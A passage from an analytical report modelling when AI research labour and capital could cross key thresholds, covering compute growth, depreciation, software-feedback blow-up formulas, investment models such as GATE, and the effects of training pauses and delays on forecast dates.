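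The error grows if purchases level off. At a constant 33.3 million H100-equivalents a year, the mistaken calculation gives a ceiling of about 100 million. The true ceiling is 133 million if chips last four years and 200 million if they last six. The mistaken calculation would therefore wrongly imply that a threshold of 120 million is unreachable.

### From chips to researchers

Applying thresholds such as parity with human researchers also requires converting computing power into AI research labour. OpenAI is the easiest company to do this for because it has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses that capacity to estimate OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 as about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Reported figures suggest that research and development used about half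 of OpenAI's computing power that year.

The next table works through the conversion. It uses Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power in use | 1.74 million H100-equivalents | 1,740,000 |
| Share for research and development | 50% | 870,000 |
| Part of that share that runs AI workers | 20% | 174,000 |
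| Workers running at any moment | 2 × 10^15 operations per second per H100, 40% of them usable, so 0.8 workers each | 139,000 |
| Human working years | 8,760 hours a year instead of 2,000 | 610,000 |
| Software efficiency | as productive per operation as a person | 610,000 |

The 20% in the third row is an illustration. Most research computing power goes to experiments and training, and OpenAI does not publish the share that runs AI workers. That share is probably changing fast, because Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was recently doubling about every month. If the share is between 5% and 50%, and the brain estimate could be ten times too high or too low, the result ranges from about 15,000 to 15 million researchers. The last row could be off by a similar factor. An AI that cannot yet do a researcher's job is worth less than one researcher,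 however many operations it performs.

Direct counts of agents are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* puts the world's stock of GB300 chips at about 1.5 million at the end of 2025. At 57.5 agents each, these chips alone could run 86 million agents at once. The brain-based method gives only 16 million workers for all 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then. A later Epoch AI estimate, summarised in *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026), has an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents in the near future if they run on cheap models. Each agent in these counts is a session of a particular model, and how many agents equal one researcher depends on the model and the work.

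Growth rates are more reliable than levels because constant errors cancel. If the brain needs ten times as many operations as Erdil and Besiroglu assume, every year's estimate falls to a tenth, but the growth rate stays the same. OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, but its computing power for research grew less than fourfold in 2025 because the share used for research fell from the year before.

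Software adds to this growth, and here too it is possible to count progress twice. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, partly because chips have improved. Combining that fall with the 68% growth of spending gives at least 15-fold growth. Using the 2.5-fold growth of computing power instead would give at least 22-fold, but would count better chips twice. The 25-fold growth in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is thus within the range of recent experience, but only for AI workers of fixed ability, which may still be unable to do the hardest research even as they become cheaper.

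### The sixfold rise at measured rates

The 46-year estimate requires AI capital to grow sixfold. Under the steady-growth formula, the time this takes depends mainly on what the factor of six refers to.

| Quantity that rises sixfold | Growth | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI capital in the 46-year model | 3.9% a year | 46 years |
| AI capital in dollars, from the end of 2025 | 59% in 2026, then 51% a year | 4.2 years |
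| Computing power | 2.5-fold a year | 2.0 years |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6-fold a year | 1.2 years |

The last row is optimistic, since additions to agent capacity are already growing more slowly than the stock. At 3.3-fold growth a year, the sixfold rise takes 1.5 years. None of these times is a new crossing date for that model, because its modellers chose the sixfold threshold to fit a date of about 46 years. But the calculation shows that the model's investment path is nothing like the current one.

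### What could slow investment

Spending cannot grow by 68% a year for long. At that rate, it would rise from $1.09 trillion in 2027 to about $5.2 trillion in 2030, or roughly 15% of US output. Companies that do AI research can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of existing chips. Epoch AI gives the example of two leading companies that start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples. They would have about 80% of the total within five years, and after that they could grow only as fast as the industry.

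Financing could become a constraint sooner. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the five largest companies' capital spending in cash was on track to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. They would then have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to cover the difference. Meta raised $29.9 billion from bonds in November 2025. Oracle announced plans in February 2026 to raise $50 billion from bonds and shares, and raised $30 billion of it within days. Alphabet has promised more than $70 billion of support for infrastructure that other companies are building, and this support does not appear in its capital expenditure.

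Lenders expect repayment whether or not AI earns the expected profits, and Wachter and Wachter warn that the companies risk bankruptcy if profits do not keep up. Demand has been strong so far. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But Satariano, Mozur and colleagues (2026) reported in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that by the summer investors were already worried that companies were spending faster than they could profit.

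At 25% depreciation, companies would have to spend about $540 billion a year replacing old equipment to maintain the AI capital stock projected for the end of 2027. That is half of that year's spending, so if investment fell by up to 50%, the dollar value of AI capital would grow more slowly or stop growing, but it would not shrink.

Shortages of components can raise spending without adding capacity. Meta gave higher component prices as the main reason for increasing its 2026 spending forecast by $10 billion. Patel expects a severe shortage of memory chips, and by 2030 he expects the main limit to be the supply of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML.

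There is less agreement about electricity. Patel does not expect power to be a problem in the United States, while Artificial Analysis considers it an increasing constraint on AI capacity. Satariano and colleagues describe local protests against data centres over electricity prices, water and pollution. Scarce power would also affect how long chips stay in use. In the Artificial Analysis test, a GB300 system runs about 24 times as many agents per megawatt as an H200 system, so a company that cannot get more electricity would have good reason to scrap working H200s and use their power for newer chips.

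## How does the date change when AI progress speeds up itself and its funding?

The calculations so far assume that investment and software follow a schedule that AI progress does not affect. If better AI instead speeds up research or attracts more money, growth accelerates and the crossing date moves earlier, sometimes by decades. The date also becomes more sensitive to the model's parameters, because a model just above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration can take ten times as long to explode as one well above it, and a model just below the threshold never explodes.

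### Software that speeds up software research

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The growth rate of software efficiency, g, is then proportional to A^(λ + φ − 1), so a 1% rise in efficiency changes the growth rate by κ%, where

κ = λ − (1 − φ)

This margin is positive exactly when the returns ratio r is above 1. Because efficiency grows at the rate g, the growth rate itself grows at the rate κg:

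dg/dt = κ × g²

The equation has a simple solution because 1/g falls by the same amount, κ, every year. It starts at 1/g0, where g0 is the initial growth rate, and reaches zero after

1/(κ × g0) years

The growth rate becomes infinite at that date, which is the finite-time blow-up. If efficiency initially triples every year, g0 is 1.1, and the blow-up comes after 9 years with κ = 0.1 and after 18 years with κ = 0.05. Errors in κ therefore have unequal effects. If κ is estimated at 0.1 but is really 0.15, the blow-up comes three years earlier than predicted, whereas if it is really 0.05, the blow-up comes nine years later.

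The date depends on λ as well as r, because κ = λ(1 − 1/r). With r = 1.2, the blow-up comes after 5.5 years if λ is 1 but after 22 years if λ is 0.25. The historical data mostly identify r, so even an estimate of r precise enough to settle whether software can explode would leave the date uncertain by a factor of four.

The blow-up date is also a poor guide to when important changes happen. Efficiency has to rise about a thousandfold each time the growth rate doubles if κ = 0.1, and a millionfold if κ = 0.05, so software may well reach its limits before the blow-up date. The table's third column gives the time until efficiency has risen 10,000-fold. In the last column, λ = 0.5 and hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, as the computing power of newly sold AI chips has recently done.

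| κ | Blow-up, fixed hardware | 10,000-fold efficiency, fixed hardware | Blow-up, growing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4.5 years | 3.8 years | 2.5 years |
| 0.10 | 9.1 years | 5.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.05 | 18 years | 6.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 0.01 | 91 years | 8.0 years | 8.2 years |
| 0 | never | 8.4 years | never |
| −0.05 | never | 10.6 years | never |

Moving κ from 0.10 to −0.05 turns an explosion into a slowdown but only doubles the time a 10,000-fold gain takes. We can therefore estimate when AI research labour will reach a particular level, such as parity with human researchers, more precisely than the blow-up formula suggests.

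Growing hardware also makes the date less fragile. If hardware grows at the rate g_C, it adds λg_C to the growth rate of g, and the blow-up comes after

(1/(λg_C)) × ln[1 + λg_C/(κg0)] years

Halving κ from 0.10 to 0.05 now delays the blow-up by 15 months instead of nine years, because chip purchases keep research accelerating while the software feedback is still weak.

### The time each improvement takes

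These formulas assume that a better algorithm contributes to research as soon as it is discovered. In practice, a company first has to test the idea, train a model and put it to use. Ord argues that this delay determines whether a blow-up is possible.

Even without delays, the possibility depends on the exact form of the feedback. If f(A) is the speed at which efficiency rises, a small step dA takes dA/f(A) years. Adding up all the steps gives the date:

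t* = ∫ 1/f(A) dA, from A0 to infinity

The total is finite if f(A) is A raised to a power above 1, as in the equations above. If the speed is proportional to A × ln A, the total is infinite, so efficiency grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date. Ord suggests that this could arise because AI researchers learn a little from one another, so that each one's contribution might rise with the logarithm of their number. Without delays, this case occurs only within a narrow range of feedback strengths.

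Delays in the feedback loop make growth without a blow-up much more common. Ord calls the time taken by one trip around the loop the generation time. If it never falls below some positive minimum, only a finite number of improvements fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so no blow-up can occur, however large the improvements are. A blow-up requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. The improvements can be small, provided that they add up without limit.

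In a model Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Because the researchers run on those computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years. The next table shows what happens if each doubling takes at least a certain minimum time.

| Shortest possible doubling | Speed after four years | Time until speed has doubled 20 times |
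|---|---|---|
| No minimum | infinite | 4.0 years |
| One month | 64 times the original | 5.1 years |
| Six months | 16 times the original | 12.0 years |

With a minimum cycle length of one month, speed ends up doubling every month, or growing about 4,000-fold a year. This growth is exponential because each cycle multiplies speed by the same factor. If each cycle added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear. If the factor kept rising, growth would stay faster than exponential but still would not become infinite in finite time.

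Ord considers a constant factor plausible and sketches the path that would follow. Progress starts at the exponential pace of human researchers, accelerates while AI shortens the cycles, continues at a faster exponential pace once the cycles can get no shorter, and levels off near some limit. The cycles vary enormously in length. Replacing today's chipmaking technology takes decades, improving the main training run takes months, and an AI system can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds. The shortest cycles probably run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes.

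This makes an explosion hard to recognise from recent data. Growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months look like the start of one, but if that pattern continued, capability would still be finite at every date. A falling doubling time is also weak evidence, because it can approach zero while the generation time stays constant. Ord therefore proposes that governments require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. The transition could still be fast even if generation time has a floor. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would take a year.

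### AI capital that pays for more AI capital

The second kind of feedback runs through money. With increasing returns, AI capital above the tipping stock M̂ pays for its own accelerating growth, according to the law of motion

dM/dt = sB × M^θ − δM

A change of variable gives the blow-up date. Let x = (M̂/M)^(θ − 1), which is 1 at the tipping stock and falls to 0 as the stock becomes infinite. Substituting it into the law of motion gives

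d(1 − x)/dt = (θ − 1)δ × (1 − x)

The distance 1 − x therefore grows exponentially at the rate (θ − 1)δ. It starts at 1 − (M̂/M0)^(θ − 1) and equals 1 at the blow-up, so

t = (1/((θ − 1)δ)) × ln[1/(1 − (M̂/M0)^(θ − 1))]

The next table uses the earlier example, in which θ = 1.5, δ = 0.2 and the tipping stock is $400 billion.

| Starting stock, $ billions | Multiple of M̂ | Initial growth rate | Blow-up |
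|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1.02 | 0.2% a year | 46 years |
| 440 | 1.1 | 1.0% a year | 31 years |
| 500 | 1.25 | 2.4% a year | 22 years |
| 800 | 2 | 8.3% a year | 12 years |
| 1,600 | 4 | 20% a year | 7 years |

The 46 years in the first row match the published estimate only by coincidence. Close to the tipping stock, halving the margin above it delays the explosion by about seven years. Statisticians could hardly measure AI capital to within 2%, so they could not tell an industry that explodes in 46 years from one that slowly disappears. At four times the tipping stock, measurement errors matter much less.

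Depreciation delays the blow-up by slowing growth and by raising the tipping stock, M̂. For the industry with $1,600 billion, the blow-up comes after 5.0 years with no depreciation, 6.9 years at 20% and 9.2 years at 30%. At 40%, the tipping stock equals the starting stock and the blow-up never comes. The five-year figure follows from a general result in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025). If a quantity M grows at least as fast as a × M^θ, with θ above 1, it blows up no later than M0^(1 − θ)/(a(θ − 1)).

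Outside investors can move the date much further. Suppose they add 10 cents a year for every dollar of AI capital. This cancels half of the 20% depreciation, and the tipping stock falls from $400 billion to $100 billion. The industry with $408 billion then explodes after 14 years instead of 46. If investors withdraw this funding, the tipping stock returns to $400 billion, so a date calculated during an investment boom may no longer hold once the boom ends.

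### What a borrowing limit does

Lenders do not normally lend unlimited amounts. Jafari and colleagues model a company that can raise outside money each year only up to a fixed fraction of its capital, and must pay for that money. They also assume that profit has diminishing returns, because large orders raise the prices of chips and power and because installing equipment quickly is expensive. Under these assumptions, capital can grow no faster than exponentially.

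Diminishing returns eventually cap the extra profit from each additional dollar of capital. Outside funding and depreciation are also proportional to capital, so the capital stock's yearly growth in dollars is at most proportional to its size. For example, suppose an additional dollar of capital earns at most 30 cents a year, investors add at most 10 cents after costs, and depreciation takes 20 cents. The long-run growth rate then cannot exceed 20% a year. At that rate, a sixfold rise takes nine years.

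The borrowing limit alone doesn't rule out an explosion. In the table above, the industry with four times the tipping stock explodes within seven years without borrowing anything, because increasing returns make its profits grow faster than its size. Diminishing returns to profit rule out an explosion funded by the industry's own profits, and the borrowing limit rules out one funded by lenders. Neither assumption is certain to hold for AI. The assumption about profit could fail if companies could replace every scarce input with more AI capital, or if larger AI companies earned more per dollar than smaller ones.

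The result also applies to capital, not capability, so AI software could still blow up on hardware that grows exponentially, as in the last column of the first table. Jafari and colleagues therefore treat the strength of the combined feedback from software and resources as a separate question. They also show that a finite power supply rules out a blow-up if capability's growth under that limit is at most proportional to its level.

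### Investment that anticipates the benefits

A fixed saving share makes investment follow income, but companies also spend money in advance of the profits they expect. The Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, includes this motive. An imaginary planner divides the world's output every year between five uses:

- consumption
- computing hardware
- research on better hardware
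- research on better software
- all other capital, such as factories and vehicles

The planner picks the path that gives people the most valuable stream of consumption over time, with less weight on the distant future. The planner also divides computing power between training more capable models and running existing ones as digital workers. Investing in AI reduces consumption now but raises it later by bringing automation closer.

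*GATE* links the date of automation to effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Below a lower threshold of effective training compute, AI can do no more tasks than it does today. Above it, each tenfold increase adds an equal share of tasks, until AI can do every task at an upper threshold. If the upper threshold is 10,000 times the lower one, the transition takes four years when effective training compute grows tenfold a year and more than eight when it grows threefold. The planner can partly make up for a smaller training run by running the model for longer on each task. In one example from the paper, a hundredfold increase in running time is worth a tenfold increase in training compute. At tenfold growth a year, AI could then do a task one year earlier, though each use would cost more.

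Adjustment costs keep the planner from buying everything at once. In *GATE*, hardware becomes more expensive the faster the stock expands, because chip factories take about two years to build and specialised equipment is scarce. If u is the amount of new hardware as a fraction of the existing stock, each unit costs

[(1 + au)^χ − 1]/(χau)

times its normal price. The constant a sets how soon costs start to rise, and χ sets how steeply they rise. The paper considers values of χ above 2. With a = 1 and χ = 3, adding half of the existing stock in a year raises the cost per unit to 1.6 times the normal price, doubling the stock raises it to 2.3 times, and quadrupling the stock raises it to 7 times. The planner therefore spreads purchases over several years, and an infinitely fast expansion would cost an infinite amount.

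In *GATE*, the stock of computing hardware loses about 30% a year to failure and obsolescence. The model measures this stock in computing power, so part of that rate counts chip progress twice, as the discussion of depreciation explains. The error matters little while purchases grow quickly. When they grow 2.5-fold a year, a 30% loss rate delays the crossing by only about three months compared with 2.4%, the retirement rate for chips that last four years.

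The resulting dates are very early. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the default settings give world economic growth of 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. Growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and it exceeds 30% a year once AI can do roughly 50% to 70%. The announcement of Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) says more cautiously that the world can accumulate enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even if hardware and software research has modest returns. The model assumes that enough computing power can automate any task, so this result is about how long the necessary investment takes.

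The early dates come largely from the planner's budget. Optimal AI investment in 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, about 65 times the total capital spending of the five largest technology companies that year. Potlogea and Ho explain that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so reaching full automation even slightly sooner can justify a huge expense. They see the gap between optimal and actual investment as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but acknowledge that investors may know something the model leaves out. A company cannot collect most of the benefits of automating the world economy, and it may expect regulation, taxes or technical obstacles that the planner ignores.

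Epoch AI added three optional assumptions to its model that slow growth. The first makes research appear less valuable to the planner, because companies do not capture all of its benefits. The second makes the planner unsure whether AI will ever automate more than 30% of tasks. The third prevents workers from changing tasks when AI takes over their old ones. The first assumption hardly changes investment in 2025. Adding the second reduces it to about 15% of world output, still far above actual spending. With all three, the economy grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and by more than 30% a year near full automation.

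*GATE* gives earlier dates than the weak-links model partly because its tasks are easier to substitute for one another. Its default elasticity of substitution is about 0.6, compared with 0.3 in Jones and Tonetti's model. Potlogea and Ho find that much stronger bottlenecks usually still allow a large acceleration within five years. But *GATE*'s planner would spend trillions of dollars on any promising route to automation, which makes bottlenecks easier to overcome than they would be at current spending.

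*GATE* has strong feedback through funding but no independent feedback within software research. Software progress depends on how much money the planner spends on it, so AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer. Potlogea and Ho describe a software explosion as impossible in the model because raising software efficiency by several orders of magnitude within a year would require the whole economy to grow by more than 1,000% a year. Progress also slows as hardware and software approach fixed limits. When efficiency is halfway to its limit on a logarithmic scale, it grows half as fast as it otherwise would.

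The funding results are therefore more useful for showing whether the date moves earlier or later than for predicting the year. Epoch AI states that the model's outputs are not its forecasts and warns that the program that searches for the planner's best choices can make errors. A calculation from actual spending is a better starting point for estimating particular dates.

### Milestones inside AI research

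The AI Futures Project's current model, by Eli Lifland and colleagues, focuses on AI research itself. Its milestones include the Automated Coder, an AI system that can automate machine-learning engineering, and later top-expert-dominating AI, which surpasses human scientists in every field. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reports that, across published forecasts from the model, the median time between the two milestones ranges from 9 to 18 months and the 90th percentile from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

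The long delays at the slow end are to be expected when feedback may be weak, because a small reduction in κ delays an explosion far more than an equal increase hastens it. The model's dates also depend strongly on its assumptions about research. For instance, Jaffe and Sherburn's faster trend in research taste moved the model's median date for superintelligence from around mid-2030 to late 2028.

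Gan uses the same two milestones in a simpler model, which has an exact solution. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. Better AI makes research up to ten times as fast, and growing computing power speeds it up further:

dF/dt = v × 10^F × e^(γt)

Time is in months, v is the initial speed, and γ is the growth rate of research capacity. Computing power doubles every six months, but quadrupling it only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every 12 months and γ = 0.058.

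The crossing time comes from separating the variables, which means moving everything that depends on F to one side and everything that depends on t to the other:

10^(−F) dF = v × e^(γt) dt

Adding up each side from the start gives

(1 − 10^(−F))/ln 10 = v × (e^(γt) − 1)/γ

and solving for t gives

t = (1/γ) × ln[1 + γ(1 − 10^(−F))/(v × ln 10)]

Gan sets v at 0.0123 so that F reaches 1 after 18 months, in line with an AI Futures Project scenario. Capability reaches the halfway point after 15 months, so the second half takes three. F would take 32 months to reach 1 if computing power stopped growing at the start, 22 months if it doubled every year, and 13 months if it doubled every three months.

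If F could rise beyond 1 under the same equation, it would become infinite after 19.2 months, about five weeks after the final milestone. Gan ends the calculation at F = 1, so this does not affect the results, but it is a reason not to extend them to superintelligence.

A pause delays the final milestone by less than its own length, because computing power keeps growing even when no one uses it for research. The next table applies the formula to a pause that begins at the Automated Coder, with research resuming at full speed when the pause ends.

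| Length of pause | Time needed afterwards | Delay to the final milestone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 months | none |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 60 months | 1.0 month | 43.0 months |

Gan focuses on what this means for an agreement between two rival countries. In the central example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly broke the agreement at the start, but only 5.7 months if it did so after two years, even though the capability gap is the same in both cases. As the agreement goes on, the other country therefore has less time to respond, and monitoring has to become more intensive to deter cheating.

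Gan acknowledges that a slowdown could change the incentive to invest, but in the model, computing power keeps doubling every six months regardless. This matters most for long pauses. During a five-year pause, computing power would grow about a thousandfold while AI companies had no better models to sell. Investors would probably pay for much less hardware than that, so the final milestone would come later than the table shows.

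## Which assumptions move the crossing date most?

The crossing date depends most on how fast AI capital grows and how long that growth lasts. While AI capital grows 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by only 2.5 years. Once investment levels off, a difference of a few percentage points in the depreciation rate can determine whether the crossing happens.

### Errors in the threshold and the growth rate

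Suppose a modeller has the path of the stock right but has set the threshold slightly too low. As the stock reaches that level, it rises by I − δM* a year, which is net investment at the crossing. It therefore covers a small extra distance in that distance divided by net investment:

dt*/dM* = 1/(I − δM*)

For example, if net investment at the crossing is 120,000 units a year, raising the threshold by 60,000 units delays the crossing by six months.

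Multiplying both sides by M* gives the delay for a proportional change:

dt*/d(ln M*) = M*/(I − δM*) = 1/g_M

where g_M is the growth rate of the stock as it crosses. The rule holds for any smooth path, including one with feedback, because it uses only the speed of the stock at the crossing.

The rule also works for large errors if growth is steady. A tenfold error (2.30 in natural logarithms) moves the date by 2.5 years when growth is 2.5-fold a year, a continuous rate of 0.92, and by 58 years when growth is 4% a year. Errors this large are realistic, since Chan and colleagues' estimate of how many researchers OpenAI's computing power could replace has an uncertainty range of a factor of ten in either direction.

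The steady-path date, ln(M*/M0)/g, is inversely proportional to the growth rate g, so a growth rate that is 1% lower makes the wait about 1% longer. A threshold that is 1% higher lengthens the wait by 0.56% if the stock has to rise sixfold, but by only 0.14% if it has to rise a thousandfold. The growth rate therefore matters more relative to the threshold when the threshold is further away.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's measure of task length, also shows that forecast dates for AI capability depend more on the doubling time than on the starting level. OpenAI's model o1 could complete tasks that take people 39 minutes, with a 50% success rate. If that length doubles every 218 days, AI reaches month-long tasks after about eight doublings, or 4.8 years. If o1's true figure was half as long, the date is about seven months later. If the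 doubling time is twice as long, the date is 4.8 years later.

The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time for a stock that must rise sixfold. Depreciation is 2% on the slow path and 20% on the fast one.

| Change | Delay at 4% growth | Delay at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| None (time to cross) | 44.8 years | 2.0 years |
| Growth rate 10% lower | 5.0 years | 79 days |
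| Threshold 10% higher | 2.4 years | 38 days |
| Spending 10% lower throughout | 2.5 years | 38 days |
| Depreciation one percentage point higher, same spending | 3.7 years | 3 days |

Fast growth makes every one of these errors less important, as long as the growth continues until the crossing.

### When the boom ends

A stock of 1 unit of computing power that grows 2.5-fold a year, with depreciation at 20%, reaches 6.25 units after two years. By then companies are buying (0.92 + 0.20) × 6.25 = 6.98 units a year. If purchases stay at that level, the stock approaches a ceiling of 6.98/0.2 = 34.9 units.

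| Threshold | Crossing if the boom continues | Crossing if purchases level off after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 years | 2.7 years |
| 20 | 3.3 years | 5.3 years |
| 30 | 3.7 years | 10.8 years |
| 34 | 3.8 years | 19.4 years |
| 40 | 4.0 years | never |

When the stock crosses 30 after the plateau, it is growing by about one unit a year, compared with 27 a year if the boom had continued. Raising the threshold by one unit therefore delays the crossing by about a year instead of two weeks.

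The date is even more sensitive to when the plateau begins. If the boom lasts three years instead of two, the stock reaches 30 after 4.1 years instead of 10.8. If the boom lasts less than about 22 months, the stock never reaches 30.

Depreciation also matters much more if the boom ends. Raising it from 20% to 25% would delay the crossing of 30 by only 17 days in a continuing boom, but after a two-year boom it would lower the stock's ceiling to 27.9, so the stock would never reach 30. If companies responded to the plateau by keeping chips longer, and depreciation fell to 15%, the stock would reach 30 after 7.9 years and 40 after 14.

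These results assume that companies buy a constant amount of computing power. Limits on finance are more likely to hold spending constant, and the performance a dollar buys has recently grown by about 49% a year. If that growth continued while spending stayed flat, the stock would reach 30 after 4.6 years and 40 after 5.3. A plateau in spending is therefore much less of an obstacle than a plateau in chip supply, at least for a threshold stated in computing power.

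### Forecasts with slower growth in computing power

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted that growth in compute would soon slow. Investors who face bills of hundreds of billions of dollars and uncertain returns tend to expand in steps and wait to see what each step earns. Larger projects also take longer from decision to finished product. The total computing power of AI chips still grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, so any slowdown has been gradual so far.

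Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to AI capability, which they measured by METR's task length. In their model, task length depends on the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Experiments are the only input to better algorithms, so algorithmic efficiency eventually grows r times as fast as the computing power available for experiments, where r is the returns ratio. If training and experiments grow together at the rate g_C, then

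growth rate of task length = e × (1 + r) × g_C

where e is the percentage rise in task length from 1% more training computation. Whitfill and colleagues estimate e at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of r of about 0.95. With these values, computing power that grows fourfold a year makes task length double about every seven months, which matches METR's record for 2019 to 2025. If computing power only doubled each year, task length would take about 14 months to double.

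Whitfill and colleagues tested whether e is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share nearly the same training methods. A single value of e fitted both families well over about four orders of magnitude of training computation. The fit levelled off slightly for the largest models, and they do not regard the evidence as decisive.

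They then applied the model to OpenAI's projection of its spending on computing power, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, AI reaches month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than on the past trend. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they require falls in the slow period. For instance, if growth fell to a quarter of its old rate in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 would slip by three years and one due in 2030 by six.

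If e declines as models grow, the delays are longer still. Week-long tasks at 50% reliability then come seven years late instead of two.

The forecast leaves out research labour, so it cannot show AI researchers speeding up progress on fixed hardware. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. If computing power grew half as fast, task length would grow about 45% more slowly instead of 50%. AI researchers could make a much larger difference. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That estimate is hard to reconcile with a model in which only experiments matter, so the forecast's delays of several years are probably too long unless experiments become the bottleneck again.

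A one-time loss of computing power delays the crossing much less than slower growth does. A company that gives up half of its chips but keeps growing its computing power 2.5-fold a year reaches any computing-power threshold about nine months late (ln 2/0.92 = 0.76 years). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses this reasoning to argue that US companies could give up a large share of their computing power and fall behind by less than most people expect.

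ChinaTalk puts Chinese companies six to seven months behind, so a nine-month delay would erase the US lead if nothing else changed. But capability also depends on algorithms, which Whitfill and colleagues roughly estimate have improved 3.5-fold a year. If that pace continued, halving the hardware would delay progress by about four months. The actual delay would probably be between four and nine months, because fewer chips also mean fewer experiments. ChinaTalk adds that Chinese companies would progress more slowly too, since they learn from US models.

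### What a six-week training delay changes

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, this pause delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

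The effect is this small mainly because researchers and their AI assistants keep looking for better methods, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. Existing models can also improve through later stages of training and better tools.

In Gan's model, even halting all research for six weeks at the start delays top-expert-dominating AI by only about 15 days. The AI Futures Project's figure is lower, which is plausible for a delay that affects only one stage of the work.

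Amodei nevertheless calls six weeks "substantial", because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The two judgements are compatible because a short delay can change which company is ahead while having little effect on when the technology arrives.

Waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model for AI research, have a larger effect because they apply to every generation of models. Lifland gives these median projections:

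| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. Even then, the delays are short compared with the uncertainty about the pace of progress.

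OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies temporarily agree not to train models beyond a set level of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. He acknowledges that this would not account for advances made outside pretraining. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) concludes that the limit would help, but less than other ways of slowing development.

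New evidence about the pace of progress has moved forecasts much further than any of these measures would. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* after METR's report on Anthropic. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given a 50% chance that AI would match the best human AI researchers before 2029. All of them now expect it in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. METR's central estimate was that progress had doubled in speed, but METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. A milestone two years away at the historical pace would be 18 months away at 1.3 times that pace and eight months away at 3 times.

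### Randomness and the blow-up date

Discoveries arrive irregularly, even when every parameter is known. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds this randomness to the model in which AI does all the research on fixed hardware. Each improvement multiplies capability by the same factor, and the wait for the next one is random but gets shorter on average as capability rises.

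With randomness, whether a blow-up happens in this model still depends only on whether r is above 1, but the date can vary widely. For illustration, Li and colleagues use parameter values from Chan and colleagues (λ = 1.40 and 1 − φ = 1.01, so r is about 1.39) and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. Without randomness, the equation then gives a blow-up after 16.7 months.

| Gain from each improvement | Average blow-up date | 90% range | Chance within a year |
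|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | almost zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 20% |

Short and long waits for improvements largely cancel out when progress consists of many small ones, but when improvements are large, a long wait for the first or second can delay the crossing. Nobody has measured the typical size of an improvement, so the width of the range of crossing dates is uncertain.

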